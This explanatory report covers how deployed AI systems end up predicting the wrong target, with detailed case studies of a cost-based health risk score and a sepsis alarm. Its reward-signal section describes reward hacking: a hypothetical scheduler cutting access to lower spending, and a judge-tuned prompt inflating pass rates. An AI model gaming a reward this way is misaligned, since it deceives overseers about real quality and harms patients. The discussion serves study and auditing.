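# Finding a Wrong Objective in a Deployed AI System from Outcome Data

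## How a deployed system can pursue the wrong objective

Engineers build many AI systems around a single measurable quantity. A predictive model learns from past records to estimate it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them, and learns to raise that score. The quantity usually stands in for something harder to measure. A hospital may want to know which patients will be seriously ill next year, but its records contain bills, diagnoses and test results rather than a direct measure of illness. Objective misspecification occurs when the chosen quantity differs from the result people want in a way that changes what the system does. A system with this fault can estimate or raise the quantity almost perfectly without producing that result.

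The *intended outcome* is what the people running a system want it to predict or bring about, such as good health; researchers also call it the "construct" or the "ideal target". The *target variable*, or label, is the recorded quantity a model learns to predict, such as next year's medical spending. The *reward signal* is the score a reinforcement learning system learns to increase. An *objective* is either a target variable or a reward signal, and it is a *proxy* when it stands in for the intended outcome. *Outcome data* are records of what happened after the system acted, gathered independently of its objective. For a model that predicts spending, blood tests from the following year would count.

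### Why a model's own test misses the error

Developers normally evaluate a predictive model by holding back part of their data, having the model predict the target variable for those cases, and measuring how close the predictions are to the labels, without checking the labels themselves. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this the "label-matching" view of accuracy, in which a model scores 100% if and only if its outputs match every label.

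*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) locates the gap by splitting a predictive system into two parts. A measurement model links the recorded proxy to the intended outcome, for example by assuming that spending tracks medical need. A prediction model links the available inputs to the proxy. Held-out data can test only the prediction model, because they don't include the intended outcome. Researchers often leave the measurement model's assumption unexamined. Of the 72 experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions that the paper reviewed, 66 treated the proxy and the intended outcome as the same thing.

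In a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and lists the worries that remain. Those worries usually concern the target or its use, so a better algorithm will not remove them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input can even worsen predictions of the true outcome while improving predictions of the proxy.

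### Inaccuracy, drift and misuse

Other faults can produce similar complaints but need different repairs. A model may have the right target but predict it badly. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. Blood oxygen is what doctors want to know, but the devices performed poorly in Black patients. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) attribute this to development on mostly white patients, which better data could correct. In their work with dozens of health organisations, insurers, technology companies and regulators, they found wrong targets far more often than this kind of inaccuracy, but this is the experience of one group of advisers, and they give no count.

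Drift is a loss of performance after deployment as conditions change from those in the training data. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* lists changes in clinical practice, patient populations and treatments as causes. A misspecified objective can be wrong from the first day without any such change, and monitoring for drift may miss it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* says hospitals can track inputs, outputs, the weight of each input, and later outcomes. Of these, only later outcomes could expose a wrong target, and only if the hospital checks outcomes other than the label.

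Misuse means applying a system to people or decisions it was not built for. This is common. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own models and buy ones that vendors developed for a different population or task. Misuse can be hard to distinguish from misspecification. A spending forecast suits an insurer drawing up a budget. If a hospital uses the same forecast to pick patients for extra care, the vendor may call this misuse, but for the hospital the objective is wrong, because misspecification depends on what the people running the system want from it.

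### The calibration test

Outcome data make it possible to tell a wrong target from a poor prediction. Call the system's score R, its target variable Y and the intended outcome H, and take two groups of people, a and b. Calibration is agreement between a score and the average result among those who receive it. The test checks calibration twice:

- Compare E[H | R, a] with E[H | R, b], the average intended outcome in each group among people with the same score.
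- Compare E[Y | R, a] with E[Y | R, b], the average of the target variable among the same people.

In the method Obermeyer and colleagues describe, an analyst sorts people into bins by score, such as tenths, and plots each group's average outcome in each bin, with a margin of error. Where a score cutoff determines who gets help, the analyst can also compare the groups among just the people above it.

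If Y differs between the groups at the same score, the model predicts its own target unevenly, as the oximeter did. If Y is equal but H differs, the prediction is sound and the target itself may be the problem. *Label choice bias* is unequal treatment of groups that results from the choice of target variable. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes it as distinct from other forms of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

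In a toy example with invented numbers, a person's need is the cost, in thousands of dollars, of treating them fully. In group A, spending equals need. In group B, people face obstacles to getting care, and spending is 0.7 times need. A model predicts spending without error and gives two people the same score, 7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (R) | 7 | 7 |
| Spending (Y) | 7 | 7 |
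| Need (H) | 7 | 10 |

The model's spending predictions are perfectly calibrated for both groups, but the member of group B is much sicker. Suppose a clinic offers extra care to everyone who scores 7 or more. A member of group A with a need of 7 qualifies, while a member of group B with a need of 9 scores 6.3 and doesn't get the extra care. Improving the prediction can't fix this, because it has no error left to remove. The comparison on Y would catch inaccuracy, such as people in group B with a score of 7 going on to spend 8. It would also catch drift. For example, if a new clinic raised group B's spending to 0.9 times need while the model kept using the old pattern, a person with a need of 10 would still score 7 but spend 9.

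The test depends on how well H is measured, and the records used to measure it have gaps. A chronic illness, for example, is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from a biased label, though a comparison with alternative outcomes sometimes can, under mild assumptions. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with several measures, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, since agreement among measures with different weaknesses is stronger evidence than any single measure.

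Comparing groups also fails to detect a target that is equally wrong for everyone. If spending reflected patients' taste for private rooms in both groups, the two curves would coincide and the comparison would reveal no problem. The warning sign would instead be that H hardly rises as R rises.

### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

The test needs the intended outcome for everyone who received a score, but the decisions under study often determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only for cases in which a particular decision was made. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem as a student consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed which decision was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused. There were no such records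 for applicants whom the officer had refused and the system would have approved. An evaluator can only calculate results for the best and worst possible outcomes among those applicants and report the range between them, which widens in proportion to their share of all applicants.

A model trained on records that show outcomes only for people who received a favourable decision learns something other than what its users think. Let Y be the outcome, X what is known about a person, and D = 1 a favourable decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of the outcome among people whom someone already chose, instead of P(Y | X). Retraining can entrench the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which every applicant would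 repay, but the lender's model accepts only one type, a tenth of the total. The lender's records show that everyone in that tenth repaid and contain no outcomes for the rest. Retraining on those records moves the model to the opposite end of its permitted range from where full records would put it.

Doctors face the same gap when treatment decisions determine which patients' recoveries can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills the gap with experts' judgements of what would have happened, which are informative but still guesses.

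*Intervention effects* arise when a decision changes the outcome that people later use to judge it. Tal recounts a project from 1995 in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana helped build models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. Caruana's neural network ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler model trained on the same data included a strange rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The likely reason, according to physicians, was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved lives. The death records were accurate, but they reflected this unequal care, and doctors deciding on admission needed to know each patient's risk under equal care.

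Once a model is in use, the decisions it influences can make its predictions look more or less accurate than they were. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives stem-cell transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial-lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't receive it and die, and the retrained model lowers their chance to 0%. In the reverse case, a model warns of septic shock, staff prevent it, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

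Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to benefit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that limits radiotherapy to the cancer patients a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients it would help. These patients then die earlier, which makes the model's ranking look even more accurate. The paper also proves, for a simple setting, that a model well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment has changed nothing and is useless for the decision. Anyone running the calibration test on a live system therefore has to check what care each group received after scoring. Outcomes recorded before the decision took effect are safer evidence, as are comparisons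 with hospitals randomly assigned to work without the model.

### When the objective is a reward signal

A reward signal in reinforcement learning plays the same role as a target variable in prediction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines reward misspecification as a case where the reward ranks one output above another but the true objective ranks them the other way. The toy example fits this definition. If spending were 0.7 times need in both groups, the score would understate need but still put the sickest people first. Because the factor applies only to group B, a person in group A with a need of 8 outranks a person in group B with a need of 10.

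A model trained to predict spending may influence spending through the decisions people base on its predictions, but its training does not push it to do so. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, selects whatever behaviour raises the reward. Suppose a clinic rewarded an automated scheduling system for lowering its patients' spending. The system could earn reward through better preventive care or by making appointments harder to get. If making appointments harder to get cut group B's spending from 0.7 to 0.5 times need, a patient in that group with a need of 10 would cost 5 instead of 7, which would raise the reward without making the patient healthier.

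Wang and colleagues give a general account of how gaps between reward and quality grow. Early in training, high reward tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the system towards kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the reward, where the link between reward and quality breaks down. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that the gap widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimiser's intent.

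A reward can be inaccurate without being harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward equal to true quality plus a constant, which is numerically wrong everywhere but still ranks every output correctly. The telltale pattern is what Wahi calls overoptimisation, in which average reward rises from one training step to the next while independently assessed quality falls. Quality may also stay the same, as it did in a production system that Wahi cites, where an AI judge checked the reasons given for each defect the system reported. A prompt change that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision of the defect reports did not change. Many of the new approvals were presumably false passes, which are results that the reward signal accepts even though they do not achieve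 the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that experienced developers have come to expect this, and advises them to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

### How data scientists choose a target

Wrong targets often begin as reasonable compromises. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen target variables in past projects. The interviewees mostly started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than starting with a concept and collecting data to fit it, as textbooks describe.

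The interviewees weighed validity (whether the target captures what they meant to measure) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the model would transfer to other places. They compromised on validity more readily than on predictive performance. Several had fixed cutoffs for predictive performance, and one used an area under the curve of 0.7 to decide whether a project went ahead. None of the examples in the study shows a comparable cutoff for validity, which Guerdan and colleagues observe does not reduce to one number.

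One researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which the available blood markers predicted better. Those markers were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the improvement may have meant little. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter about a model for clinical use. Others were more careful about validity. One developer of teaching software used pupils' work in an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability, then checked it against proper test scores from the few schools that had them.

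The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because there were only fifteen interviewees and they came from the authors' professional networks. But one of their projects shows how easily a team could miss such a flaw. A health data analyst had built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. The analyst then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would apply the model to everyone who came in. The team found no workaround and abandoned the project.

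## A health risk score that predicted spending instead of illness

The coeliac team caught its mistake before any clinic relied on the model, but hospitals across the United States were already using a patient risk score when outside researchers discovered that it had the wrong target. The researchers had no help from the company that sold the score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the score ranked patients by what their care would cost, while hospitals used it to find the patients who needed the most help. A Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

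The paper did not name the product. MarketBeat's *Racial bias in health care software aids whites over blacks* (2019) reported that Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, acknowledged that the software was its own. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro.

### What the hospital used the score for

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose whom to consider. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If patients scored above the 55th percentile, it sent their names and background information to a primary care doctor, who considered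 whether they would benefit.

The model took in a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Its target variable was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Ideally, a hospital would rank patients by how much the programme would help them, which means estimating how each would fare with and without it. Health systems avoid this difficult causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most. The developers then used spending to represent need. The study tested whether spending was a fair stand-in for need, but did not test whether the neediest patients gain the most.

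### Linking scores to later health

The sample consisted of primary care patients covered between 2013 and 2015 by risk-based contracts, under which a hospital shares the financial risk of its patients' care. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black, followed for 11,929 patient-years, and 43,539 who identified as White, followed for 88,080. About 71% had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

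For each patient and year, the researchers matched the score with insurance claims, which recorded the cost of care, and electronic health records, which contained diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs such as blood pressure. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to forecast.

Checking whether the score treated Black and White patients equally requires comparing patients with equal scores, because Black patients had more active chronic conditions, 1.90 on average against 1.20 for White patients. Black patients also had higher average spending, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, and made up 17.7% of patients above the automatic cutoff but 11.9% of the sample. Someone who saw only the spending and cutoff figures could wrongly conclude that the score favoured Black patients.

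### Equal costs, unequal illness

The model did well at predicting spending, which was its target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, a difference of 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of 4%. Costs were roughly equal at every other score level too, so an audit that checked only spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

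Black patients were, however, in worse health than White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions (4.8 versus 3.8). This count includes only diagnosed conditions, so the researchers also compared direct measurements. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies imply that gaps of this size are associated with differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively, although the researchers did not measure deaths.

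At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. According to the paper, these differences were present at any level of the score. Obermeyer and colleagues were slightly more cautious in the 2021 *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, writing that Black patients were sicker on most laboratory measures and at most score levels.

The score underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. When the researchers held constant the specific illnesses instead of just their number, the gap was $1,144, so a different mix of illnesses explains only about a third of the original gap. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs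 for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and on discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital's data could not show how much each cause contributed. Whatever the causes, a model that accurately forecast spending would reproduce the gap.

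The programme might have distorted the comparison by changing enrolled patients' health within the same year. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect on the health measures, but its effect on spending is less certain. A reanalysis in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that the error rates of cost as a proxy for illness differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. One explanation is that closer supervision leads to more treatment, and so to higher costs for the same number of conditions. But only 1.3% of patient-years involved enrolment, so the programme is unlikely to explain a health gap found across the whole range of scores.

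### How many patients the gap affected

To show what the disparity meant for access, the researchers simulated a score with no such gap in health. The procedure at the 97th percentile was:

1. Take a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, swap their places.
3. Repeat until the patients on either side of the cutoff are equally healthy.

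Among patients above the cutoff, who were identified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the study's best-known result, and it is easy to misread. The swaps use the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not available to any model in advance, so the simulation measures the size of the disparity and does not predict what a repaired model would achieve. The result also concerns only which patients are automatically identified for the programme. The paper's abstract refers to patients "receiving additional help", but many of those above the cutoff never joined.

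### Three models that differed only in their target

The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three models of their own. They used the same training method for all three, excluded race, and trained on a random two-thirds of the data. The models differed only in what they predicted. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

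The researchers then took the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third of the data and calculated these patients' share of the whole group's spending and illness.

| Target of the model | Share of total spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
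| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target. Obermeyer and colleagues describe performance on the other outcomes as notably similar, with gaps of no more than 4.4 percentage points between the best and worst model. Some of the losses are larger in relative terms, with the illness model's top group accounting for about a quarter less total spending than the spending model's. Still, the racial make-up of the top group changed far more than predictive performance did, with the share of Black patients almost doubling.

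A difference in make-up shows that the choice of target matters, but which target is right depends on what the programme is for. If the aim is to prevent emergencies, the relevant measure is avoidable spending, on which the model trained on illness did almost as well as the model trained on total spending (18.2% against 18.7%). The model trained on avoidable spending did better than the total-spending model on both avoidable spending and illness. A hospital with that aim would therefore have lost little or nothing by dropping total spending as its target.

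Some buyers have only cost data to use as a training target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a partial remedy for them using data released from the study. They trained two models to predict future costs, one using demographics, current health and past spending, and the other using current health alone. They report that the simpler model identified more high-need patients at every programme size they tried. Past spending helps a model predict future spending partly because it reflects who gets care, which is also why spending is a misleading measure of need.

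### The case for predicting cost

The developers had reasons for choosing spending. Care management programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may offer the most scope for saving. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated ten widely used risk models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said spending is also practical because it summarises many health needs in a single number that is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

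Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting spending was a reasonable choice, but they argue that it does not fit how the programmes work. By their account, care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that lead to catastrophic hospital bills, and it raises some other costs, such as primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cares only about money therefore has reason to predict avoidable costs, or illness itself.

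The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because a patient with several well-managed conditions may benefit less from a nurse's attention than one with a single neglected disease. The study shows that spending understates Black patients' needs, but finding out who benefits most from the program would take a different study, such as one that offered places at random and compared the results.

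### Whether doctors corrected the score

Optum called the findings "misleading". In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the company argued that the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. MarketBeat reported that the company also argued hospitals could and should add their own social and economic data. UnitedHealth Group told the Star Tribune that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

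UnitedHealth's statement is accurate, and it describes the problem well. The argument about doctors is an empirical claim, and the study had data on it. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers compared this with simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

- Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black.
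- Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have produced 26.9%.
- Ignoring the original score and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have produced 29.2%.

Actual enrolment was therefore very close to a random draw among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true of illness, with enrolled patients accounting for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 7.6% for selection by predicted health overall.

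These figures show that the whole process, doctors included, corrected very little of the score's error. They do not isolate doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and other administrative factors that the simulations left out. Doctors also had little opportunity to correct the error, because they were asked to consider only patients above the 55th percentile, so sick patients with lower scores never came up for review.

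### The company's replication and the joint repair

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after completing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. This is strong confirmation because the manufacturer had nothing to gain from finding the fault, and its data covered far more people than a single hospital's could.

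The two sides then tried to fix the score by replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the existing data, inputs (still without race) and training process. In a test on the company's stored data, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test did not measure what happened to patients at any hospital. The team worked on the fix without pay and planned to build better health measures into a later version of the product.

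### What happened to the product afterwards

Officials reacted quickly. The Star Tribune reported that New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, asking the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. In *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters to two federal agencies and five large health companies.

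There is much less evidence on adoption. Obermeyer testified before the US Senate in February 2024 (transcript in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026) that the company's initial response had been very positive, but that it was unclear whether the company was now selling the repaired model or the original. No company with a similar product had publicly disavowed the product or confirmed that it had stopped using it. The written version of the testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), makes the stronger claim that many of the biased algorithms remained in use.

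That last statement is Obermeyer's expert belief, and he told the senators he based it on having seen no evidence of withdrawal. The number of people affected is also uncertain. The 2019 paper cites an industry estimate of 200 million Americans a year for this whole class of tools, while Obermeyer told the Senate about 150 million. The committee's chairman guessed during the hearing that 100 million patients were still facing discrimination. No public record shows how many hospitals changed their target, and the fault has not been measured in comparable detail since 2019.

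There is better evidence that the problem extended beyond one product. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020) summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found similar problems in several algorithms at hospitals across the country. The spending gap also appears in national data. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports average annual spending of about $4,000 for Black respondents to a federal survey and $5,900 for White respondents. In 2015–2016, 7.1% of Black respondents and 10.7% of White respondents were among the top tenth of spenders. Any model that picks out future high spenders in such data will tend to select Black patients less often than White patients.

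### Which access made the finding possible

Researchers outside a company usually have to infer how its algorithm works from what it does. Here they could combine the model's scores, stated target and inputs with records of what later happened to patients:

- The scores and later health records showed that equally scored patients were not equally sick.
- The stated target and the spending records ruled out inaccurate prediction as the main cause.
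- The inputs allowed the researchers to train new models on the same kinds of data and measure how much the choice of target mattered by itself.

These steps required neither the model's internal formula nor the manufacturer's permission, because the hospital, as a customer, already held the scores, claims and medical records. The researchers report that they had no contact with the company until they had finished, and that no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish. Medical privacy prevented them from releasing the records, so they published their code with a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one. Outsiders can rerun the method, but they cannot check the original numbers without a hospital's cooperation.

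In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer argued that regulators could manage with less. Developers would have to state exactly what their model predicts, and could no longer describe a cost forecast as a measure of "health risks" or "health needs". An independent party would then test the predictions on new data, overall and for legally protected groups. Developers would not have to reveal trade secrets. But if the stated target is cost, testing accuracy against cost would again give a reassuring result, so the scheme works only if buyers notice that cost is the wrong target for them or if the testers also check health. Obermeyer disclosed an interest as co-founder of Dandelion Health, a company that offers free testing of medical algorithms.

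### The Playbook's four steps

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* turns the study into a procedure for organisations that use such models. Obermeyer and colleagues divide it into four steps.

**Inventory.** The organisation lists every algorithm it uses or is developing, and puts a senior person in charge of the list. "Algorithm" here covers any quantitative information meant to inform a decision, including simple scoring rules. Staff may not think of a risk score as an algorithm, so it may help to search databases for words such as "score", "risk" and "predict".

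In the screening step, someone writes down what each algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. The actual target can be hard to identify. In one example, a hospital team describes its software as a "risk engine", and the fact that it predicts a year's medical costs appears only in the developer's promotional material. At each score level, the organisation then compares groups on both targets.

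The right comparison depends on the decision. In an emergency department, quickly assessing someone who turns out to be fine does little harm, while missing a critical illness can be fatal. For their study of triage at a large medical centre, the authors therefore asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then checked how often the existing triage index caught them. It caught them much more often in White patients than in Black patients. Part of the index is a nurse's forecast of the resources a patient will use, and resource use varies with race and insurance.

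If the target is wrong, the organisation retrains the model on a target closer to the ideal one. Where no suitable records exist, it may have to collect them. One organisation that worked with the authors wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual approach treats anyone without a blood sugar test as healthy, so the organisation trained its model only on people who had been tested. It then used the model to predict who among the untested was at high risk, and planned to send those people home testing kits. If nothing works, the organisation using the algorithm should stop using it.

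In the prevention step, a permanent team keeps the inventory current, schedules audits and gives staff a safe way to report concerns. For each model, the team records both targets and the model's performance on each, so that a later buyer or auditor does not have to reconstruct them.

The Playbook's most important claim is that no basic check will reveal a wrong target. Someone has to say what the model should be predicting and test the model against that. The cost score supports this claim because it passed the checks on its own target, cost.

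*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a more recent metric, AEquity, to data from this case, using a sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers from each racial group. AEquity can flag total cost as a biased target and help choose a fairer one by comparing total costs with avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues had already tried all three targets. Software can make this comparison quickly and with few records, but a person still had to propose illness as an alternative to cost.

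## A sepsis alarm judged against a different definition of sepsis

Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, sold a sepsis alarm whose fault was less obvious than the one in the spending case, where the target and the intended outcome had different names. Epic and the hospital researchers who tested the alarm agreed that it should predict sepsis, but they disagreed about which patients had sepsis and when it began.

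Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection in which organs stop working properly. Each year 1.7 million US adults develop it, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. An alarm is therefore most useful if it sounds before doctors suspect sepsis.

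Epic released its alarm in 2018 as part of its records software. Epic's Emily Barey said in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the model used 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, past hospital stays and medication orders. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. In 2021 the alarm had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

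### Billing codes or clinical signs

Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the alarm, objected to both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Doctors also sometimes miss sepsis, and a model trained on these labels learns to predict when they will recognise it.

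Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used a clinical definition of sepsis that combined two standards. One was the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. Under these criteria, the time of onset depends on the patient's condition as well as the doctor's response.

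This definition is closer to the illness, but it still depends partly on what doctors do. One standard uses diagnosis codes, and the CDC's requires blood cultures and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised could be missing from both Epic's count and the researchers'. This is a form of the selective labels problem.

### What the alarm caught and missed

The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The alarm's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

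At Michigan's threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

Doctors were already treating most of the cases the alarm caught. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics, meaning before onset or within three hours afterwards. The other 183 are the patients the alarm might have helped. They make up 7% of all sepsis cases, which several news reports misdescribed as 7% of the cases doctors had missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients the alarm missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The alarm therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients who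 did not get timely antibiotics, or about a fifth.

### How label leakage inflates accuracy

A model can look accurate because its inputs reveal what doctors already suspect. Researchers call this *label leakage*. An example with invented times shows how it happens:

1. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. At 10:15 the model takes in the antibiotic order, and the patient's score rises above the alert threshold.
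3. At 10:55 laboratory results show organ dysfunction, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.
4. An evaluator later finds a high score 40 minutes before onset and counts it as a successful early warning.

The alert gave the doctor no new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to each of three cutoff times.

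| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

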